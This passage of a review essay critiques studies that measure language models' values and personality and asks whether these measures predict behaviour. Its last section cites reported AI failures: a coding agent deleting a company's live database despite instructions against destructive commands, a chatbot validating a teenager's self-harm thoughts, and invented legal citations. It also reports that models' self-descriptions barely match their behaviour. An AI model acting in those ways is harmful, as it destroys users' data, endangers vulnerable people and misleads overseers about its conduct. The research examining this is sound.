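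However, GPT-5.1's rankings also changed considerably when the researchers reworded the prompt. Its average rankings under the two wordings had a correlation of only 0.10 at the lower temperature and 0.30 at the higher one, though there were only three runs for each wording. Models may not be able to rank 140 statements reliably in one answer, and an unreliable ranking will correlate weakly with any other. Asking models to compare a few statements at a time would show whether the difference from people remains.

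The study also can't reveal a dimension that people lack, because the statements come from Schwartz's theory and two theories of human morality. Zheng and colleagues kept the statements fixed to compare structures. Their method could show that models organize human values in an unfamiliar way, but a new value would have no statement to represent it.

### Running the free-text method on people

The most important comparison for testing the uniqueness claim is still missing. ValueLex and Schwartz used different methods as well as different respondents, so either could explain why their dimensions differ. Giving people the same free-text task that ValueLex gave language models would remove the difference in method.

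Researchers could put ValueLex's 15 prompts to several thousand people. Half could be people who answer questions for a living, such as librarians, pharmacists and support staff. Their prompts would name their job in place of "as an LLM". The other half could answer about their lives in general. The researchers would then extract and group the words with the same program ValueLex used. If the first group's answers produced Competence and Integrity and the second group's produced family, health and faith, that would strongly support the job explanation.

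Changing the models' role instead would be less informative. A post-trained model that answers as a private person will probably mention family, but it may only be playing a character. People actually have both jobs and private lives, so comparing their answers in the two roles can show how much the question alone changes the result.

For GPLA, people could answer the same 123 requests for advice, and GPV could score what they wrote. Researchers could then compare each factor's loadings in people (*a*) and models (*b*) with a congruence coefficient:

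congruence = Σ*ab* / √(Σ*a*² × Σ*b*²)

Suppose accuracy, efficiency and empathy have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 on a factor in models. If the loadings in people are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2, the congruence between the two sets is 0.99. If they are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.8, it falls to 0.62, because accuracy loads highly with empathy instead of efficiency. Psychologists usually treat 0.95 or more as the same factor and anything below 0.85 as a different one.

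The people would need to answer the requests as advisers, and the scorer shouldn't know who wrote each answer. Models also tend to write longer and more cautious replies, so researchers should match the answers for length. If a dimension such as Rationality then appeared in models but not in people giving the same kind of advice, that would be much better evidence of a distinctive value than any difference from Schwartz's list.

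## Whether the dimensions predict what models do

An inventory of values is most useful if a model's scores on it predict how the model will behave elsewhere. Psychologists call this predictive validity, the degree to which scores on a measure predict later behavior or outcomes. For example, if a questionnaire's security score has predictive validity, people with high scores should buy more insurance than people with low ones.

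A factor structure only describes how scores relate to each other, so even a tidy one doesn't establish predictive validity. Suppose twenty models rate themselves on six statements about brevity, such as "I get to the point". If each model gives all six statements similar ratings, the statements will form one factor with a high alpha, and the factor will reappear whenever researchers repeat the questions. This could happen even if the models that claimed to be brief wrote the longest answers. Researchers therefore need to check the ratings against a second measurement, taken from different behaviour, that could contradict them.

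### Ranking models by safety

Ye and colleagues compared GPLA's five factors with Schwartz's values in two practical tests. In the first, they tried to predict which of two models is safer. They gave models prompts from SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark designed to provoke unsafe answers, and used GPV to score the values in the answers. They then trained a linear classifier to rank pairs of models by their safety scores on the same benchmark.

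The classifier multiplies a model's score on each value by a weight and adds up the results to get a total, *s*. The probability that model *i* is safer than model *j* is then

*P* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*ᵢ) + exp(*s*ⱼ))

Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the known rankings as well as possible. The table gives the average weights from the study, along with invented scores for two models:

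| Factor | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | 0.81 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Rule-Following | 0.78 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Rationality | 0.77 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Risk-Taking | −0.74 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Self-Competence | −0.89 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| *Total* | | 0.73 | 0.04 |

The classifier would give model A a 67% chance of being the safer of the two. Its accuracy is the share of pairs that it ranks correctly:

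| Values used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPLA's five factors | 87% ± 9 |
| Schwartz's four broad groups | 81% ± 15 |
| Schwartz's ten values | 74% ± 16 |
| Guessing | 50% |

GPLA's factors did best, but their six-point lead over Schwartz's four groups is smaller than either spread. The four groups also beat the ten values, even though they are combinations of those values and contain no extra information. This is probably due to overfitting, because a classifier with few models to learn from can use extra weights to fit chance patterns in the training data. A comparison of five factors with ten values therefore partly reflects the number of inputs. Reducing Schwartz's ten values to their five largest components would make the comparison fairer.

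Ranking the models by safety may also be fairly easy. Ye and colleagues list safety scores for 17 models, 11 of which scored between 88 and 98 and six between 44 and 83. A method that could only tell these two groups apart, and guessed on pairs within a group, would rank 74% of all pairs correctly on average. The classifier's five weights are also similar in size, so it roughly adds three factors and subtracts two. One broad dimension from responsible to reckless might predict safety almost as well as all five.

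Ye and colleagues also report that models whose values were more consistent between GPV's questions and the SALAD-Bench prompts tend to be safer, with a correlation of 0.73 across the 17 models. But the three least safe models are also the three least consistent, and the correlation among the other 14 is −0.03. Those three may be weak models that do many things badly.

### Values and safety from the same prompts

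This test probably doesn't measure prediction, because both the values and the safety scores come from SALAD-Bench. Ye and colleagues seem to have collected new answers and taken the safety scores from the benchmark, but they don't say whether any answer counted towards both measures.

Even if the two scores came from separate answers, they would describe the same kind of behaviour. Suppose a user asks how to forge a prescription, and a model refuses because forgery is illegal and could hurt someone. The refusal counts as safe, and the evaluator will probably also judge that it supports legality and well-being. The value scores may be accurate, but using them to rank models by safety doesn't show how the models behave outside the tests.

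Ye and colleagues already have most of what they need for a better test, since they also scored the same 17 models on GPV's requests for advice. A classifier that could rank models on SALAD-Bench using only the values in that advice would be predicting one kind of behaviour from another. It should also be tested on model families that were not in its training data.

### Training towards a target profile

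In the second test, Ye and colleagues trained models towards a chosen profile of values, to see which list of values makes the better target. They adapted an existing method called BaseAlign:

1. Take pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, and score both on each value.
2. For each value, find the target that is closest to the preferred answers and furthest from the rejected ones.
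3. Train the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers whose values are close to the target.
4. Measure how helpful and harmless the trained model's answers are.

For step 2, they choose the target *x* that minimizes the sum, over all pairs, of

|*x* − preferred| − |*x* − rejected|

Suppose a preferred answer scores 0.6 on Rule-Following and the rejected one scores 0.2. A target of 0.4 is equally far from both scores. Any target from 0.6 to 1 is closer to the preferred score by 0.4, so all of these targets fit the pair equally well. When preferred answers usually score higher, the best target therefore tends to be near the top of the scale. GPLA's five targets are all extreme, −1 for Risk-Taking and 1 for the rest. They show which direction people preferred, but not how far people would want a model to go. An assistant that matched them perfectly would oppose every risk, including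 a sensible change of career.

| Target profile | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's ten values, original BaseAlign | −1.52 | 2.15 |
| Schwartz's ten values, adapted method | −1.40 | 2.13 |
| GPLA's five factors, adapted method | −1.26 | 2.16 |

With the same method, GPLA's factors improved harmlessness by 0.14 and helpfulness by 0.03. The adaptations had already improved harmlessness by 0.12 without any new values. The helpfulness gain is probably negligible, and it is hard to tell whether the harmlessness gain is meaningful because Ye and colleagues report neither the spread across repeated runs nor the scores before training.

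The Schwartz target may also have been poor. In the original method, researchers set it by hand, with 1 for achievement and 0 for hedonism. The new procedure reversed these, so it rewarded the model as much for supporting pleasure as for supporting benevolence. Ye and colleagues consider the two targets a close match, and the other eight values do match closely. But if rewarding hedonism made the answers less harmless, GPLA's advantage would come from a bad target rather than better dimensions. Retraining with the hedonism target set to 0 would show whether this happened.

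Self-Competence has a target of 1 here, but it had the largest negative weight in the safety classifier, so training towards this target pushes the model in a direction that the first test associates with less safety. People may like answers that encourage confidence even if the safest models give fewer of them.

This second test shows that GPLA's factors can serve as a training target, which is useful but different from predicting behaviour. Liu and colleagues gave ValueMap a more demanding test by comparing its predictions of training's side effects with the effects they measured.

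### A questionnaire written for models

A more direct approach is to compare how models describe their own behaviour with how they behave. Earlier comparisons used human personality tests, so any mismatch could have come from applying human concepts to models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this explanation by writing a questionnaire about things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for.

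The questionnaire began with 12 candidate dimensions from research on models' behaviour, including excessive agreement with users, unnecessary refusals and apologizing. For each one, Contreras wrote 20 statements and five multiple-choice scenarios. About half the statements describe the opposite of their dimension. Twenty-five models from 17 developers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each statement 30 times from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with a new conversation for every answer.

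Contreras ran an exploratory factor analysis on the first 15 rounds and kept the 100 statements that loaded clearly on a single factor. They form five factors:

| Factor | Statements | A high score means the model describes itself as | Alpha | Congruence between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | adapting to users and engaging with them | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Deference | 26 | keeping to the request and withholding judgment | 0.97 | 0.97 |
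| Guardedness | 16 | cautious, and likely to refuse ambiguous requests | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Boldness | 10 | original, confident and opinionated | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Verbosity | 19 | adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of help | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The last column compares each factor's loadings in the first 15 rounds with those in the last 15, and all five congruence values exceed the usual standard of 0.95. However, both halves contain the same 25 models, so this mainly shows that models answer the same questions in much the same way each time. Contreras acknowledges this and repeated the analysis 17 times, leaving out a different developer each time. At least 90% of the statements stayed on their original factor. Verbosity had the weakest result, with its congruence falling to 0.61 without OpenAI's four models.

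The overall fit was poor. The CFI was 0.53 in a strict confirmatory analysis and 0.65 in a more flexible version that lets statements load on several factors, both below the minimum of 0.90 that Contreras had set before collecting any data. The RMSEA was within its maximum of 0.08, at 0.079 and 0.072. The number of factors is also partly a choice. The planned procedure, which keeps every factor larger than those found in random data, gave 19, but Contreras judged most of these too small to interpret and chose five after comparing solutions with five to nine. These five account for 31% of the variation in the 240 statements.

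The same models also took the BFI-44, the personality questionnaire in Han and colleagues' memory tests. None of the 25 correlations between its five traits and the new factors was significant after correction for the number of tests. The largest was 0.53, between Boldness and extraversion. This is weak evidence that the factors are new, because 25 models are too few to tell whether a correlation as large as 0.53 is real.

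### Opposite statements that score the same way

Contreras worded about half the statements so that agreeing with them would lower the score, but none of the final five scales mixes the two kinds of statement. Agreeing with any statement on the Guardedness, Boldness or Verbosity scale raises the score, and agreeing with any on the Responsiveness or Deference scale lowers it.

Some statements scored in the same direction are nearly opposites. A model scores higher on Boldness if it says it states things plainly without qualification, but also if it says it adds reminders that individual situations differ. It scores higher on Responsiveness if it denies treating instructions as a mere starting point, and also if it denies following them exactly. A model that strongly disagreed with every statement would therefore get the highest possible scores for Responsiveness and Deference and the lowest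 for the other three dimensions.

This pattern would be expected if the scales partly measure response bias, which Meyer and colleagues found to account for most of the differences between models on a personality test. The three strongest correlations between models' factor scores also have the signs that such a bias would produce: −0.64 between Deference and Guardedness, −0.63 between Responsiveness and Boldness, and 0.43 between Responsiveness and Deference. But a general habit of agreeing would strengthen all ten correlations, and the other seven are weak, at 0.28 or less in size, so response bias is probably only part of the explanation.

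Contreras warns that agreement bias may inflate the alphas, but reports that forward and reversed statements differ by at most 0.22 points within a factor. That seems to be a difference in averages, which could be small even if some models agree far more readily than others. Contreras has released the data, so anyone could calculate how readily each model agrees across all 240 statements, remove this from the ratings and repeat the factor analysis.

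### Comparing self-descriptions with behaviour

To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 casual requests, four for each factor. One user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes, and another asks when the Roman Empire fell. Each model answered every request five times, giving 2,500 answers. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these on five statements, one per factor, such as that the model held back from fully engaging. Three language models together rated all 2,500, but none rated answers from its own developer's models.

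Ratings by a few people are noisy, which limits how strongly anything can correlate with them. Contreras estimated the noise by splitting each model's ratings into random halves and comparing the two. The corrected correlation is

*r* / √(*r*ₓₓ × *r*ᵧᵧ)

where *r* is the observed correlation and the other two terms are the reliabilities of the self-descriptions and the human ratings. For Verbosity, whose reliabilities are 0.99 and 0.31, no observed correlation should exceed about 0.56. The one Contreras found was 0.40, or 71% of that limit.

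| Factor | Self-description and people | Self-description and judge models | People and judge models | Reliability of people's ratings | First column, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
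| *Average* | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | | |

People and the judge models agreed fairly well about how the 25 models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves were almost uncorrelated with people's ratings. The average correlation was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). The mismatch is clearest for guardedness, because people's ratings were most reliable there. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick also described itself as less guarded than average, but people rated it among the most guarded.

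Verbosity is a partial exception, but its interval is wide (−0.18 to 0.70), and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Self-described verbosity barely correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12). It correlated more strongly with the number of offers of further help (0.35), so it may reflect a habit of adding extras more than the length of answers.

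The choice of requests may have made the dimensions look less accurate than they are. People rated guardedness in every kind of answer, including ones about crocodiles and litter boxes, where even a very cautious model has little reason to hold back. On the four requests written to bring out caution, such as one for a thriller scene about getting a fake driving licence, the correlation for Guardedness was 0.35 instead of −0.14, but with so few ratings this could easily be chance. On the four requests for Responsiveness, the correlation was −0.42, but people's ratings there had a reliability of about zero. A few dozen requests that call for caution, each with several raters, would give a much better test. In an earlier version of the paper, Contreras scored some statements in the wrong direction and reported a positive correlation for Guardedness, which disappeared after the correction.

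For Responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions matched judge models' ratings (0.53) much better than they matched people's ratings (0.18). The difference is only just significant, in a single test, but it remained when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks. The same idea of how a good assistant sounds may shape both models' self-descriptions and their ratings of each other. This matters for model-native inventories because nearly all of them use one model to score another. A developer who checked the self-descriptions only against a judge model would have thought they were fairly accurate.

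### Statements and scenarios

Before looking at behaviour, Contreras also found a mismatch between models' scores on the statements and on the scenarios. In each of the 60 scenarios, a model reads about a user's request and chooses the reply it would be most likely to give. The four options range from least to most of the trait and appear in shuffled order each time. For each of the 12 candidate dimensions, Contreras correlated the statement scores with the scenario scores across models. The average correlation was −0.067, so knowing which model claimed to refuse most readily did not help predict which would choose the most restrictive reply in a scenario.

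Both formats are self-report, since choosing a reply from a list isn't the same as writing one. The result shows that models' accounts of themselves depend heavily on the form of the question, but it doesn't directly show which form is closer to their behaviour. Contreras suggests that the two formats involve different processes.

Poor candidate dimensions could also explain the disagreement. The factor analysis split up their statements, and the Responsiveness factor alone included statements from 11 of the 12 dimensions. If responses to a dimension's 20 statements aren't correlated, their average doesn't measure any one trait, so it can't be expected to match the average of five scenarios. Response bias is a less likely cause, because about half the statements in each dimension were reversed, which should largely cancel it out. Sorting the scenarios by the five final factors and comparing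 the scores again would show whether the formats still disagree.

Contreras's questionnaire measures behavioural traits, such as how much a model elaborates, rather than values. Its results are most relevant to inventories built from models' self-descriptions, especially ValueLex. A model's caution is much easier to check than its commitment to integrity, so if models describe their caution badly, their descriptions of their integrity deserve even less trust. But part of the mismatch between self-description and behaviour may come from the questionnaire's agreement scale, which ValueLex doesn't use. The results are less relevant to GPLA and *Values in the Wild*, which infer values from what models write to users.

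Contreras concludes that human concepts can't explain the gap between self-description and behaviour, because the new questionnaire doesn't use them. This seems right. Writing items for models doesn't make the models' answers accurate, and an inventory can be model-native in all three senses and still fail to predict what models do.

### Self-ratings, developers' documents and known failures

In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves from 0 to 100 on 464 pairs of opposites, such as orderly and chaotic. The researchers converted these ratings to six dimensions, including Fool–Hero and Angel–Demon. The dimensions come from a survey in which people rated 2,000 fictional characters on the same pairs, so they aren't model-native.

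The closed models, such as GPT-5.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly described themselves as heroic and angelic. GPT-5.0's closest matches included Data, the android in *Star Trek*. Most open models gave weaker or more contradictory descriptions. Llama 4, for instance, rated itself as kind and respectful but also as traitorous and ferocious.

To measure coherence, the researchers predicted each of a model's ratings from its other 463, using the way traits go together in fictional characters. If introverted characters are usually also reserved, a model that calls itself introverted should also call itself reserved. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings ranged from 0.76 to 0.87 for the closed models and was below 0.5 for the open ones. But a model's ratings can be coherent without describing it accurately, just as anyone who has read the Sherlock Holmes stories could give 464 coherent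 ratings while answering as Holmes.

The contrast between open and closed models is also less clear than it seems. Prama and colleagues count DeepSeek V3, which scored 0.77, as closed, although they quote its developer's commitment to releasing its models openly. They also give the temperature as 1 in one passage and as 0 for the closed models in another. If the open models ran at 1 and the closed ones at 0, the open models' ratings would vary more by chance, which would make those models look less coherent.

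The part of the study most relevant to prediction compares the models' self-ratings with their developers' documents. Two annotators matched descriptions of each model family in published principles, specifications and technical reports to the trait pairs. The most frequent traits were knowledgeable (26 passages), competent (25), obedient (25), analytical (20) and transparent (18). The researchers then looked at how one model from each of eight developers rated itself on the 20 most frequent pairs.

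Nearly all the models rated themselves as knowledgeable and competent, which matches their developers' documents. They differed more on obedience. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated itself closer to obedient, while Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3 rated themselves closer to rebellious, even though obedience is among the three traits that DeepSeek's documents mention most. Claude rated itself as kind, which its developer emphasizes, but so did Qwen and Llama, whose developers emphasize other traits more. The self-ratings therefore don't always match the developers' descriptions. Where they do, the comparison can't show whether training gave the model the trait or only taught the model to claim it.

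Prama and colleagues then set the claimed traits against failures reported in court cases, the press and other research:

| Claimed traits | Reported failure | System |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable, precise | Lawyers filed documents citing cases that didn't exist | ChatGPT, Google Bard |
| Kind, attentive | A lawsuit alleges that a chatbot validated a 16-year-old's thoughts of self-harm | ChatGPT |
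| Obedient, careful | A coding agent deleted a company's live database, despite instructions against destructive commands | Cursor, running on Claude |

These cases show that systems whose developers promise accuracy, care and obedience can fail badly at each. They are also a good reason not to treat a model's description of itself as evidence that it is safe to use. But they can't show that self-ratings fail to predict behaviour, because nobody measured these failures in the 22 models that rated themselves. Bard isn't one of the 22, and the researchers don't match the other cases to the versions that were.

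A self-rating can also be accurate even if the model has a few serious failures. A model that is usually precise may still invent an occasional legal citation. To test the self-ratings, the researchers could ask all 22 models for legal citations, count how many each one invents, and check whether models that rate themselves as more precise invent fewer. They plan instead to have people rate each model on the same 464 pairs. That would show whether the models' self-ratings match people's impressions, but not whether the self-ratings predict particular failures.
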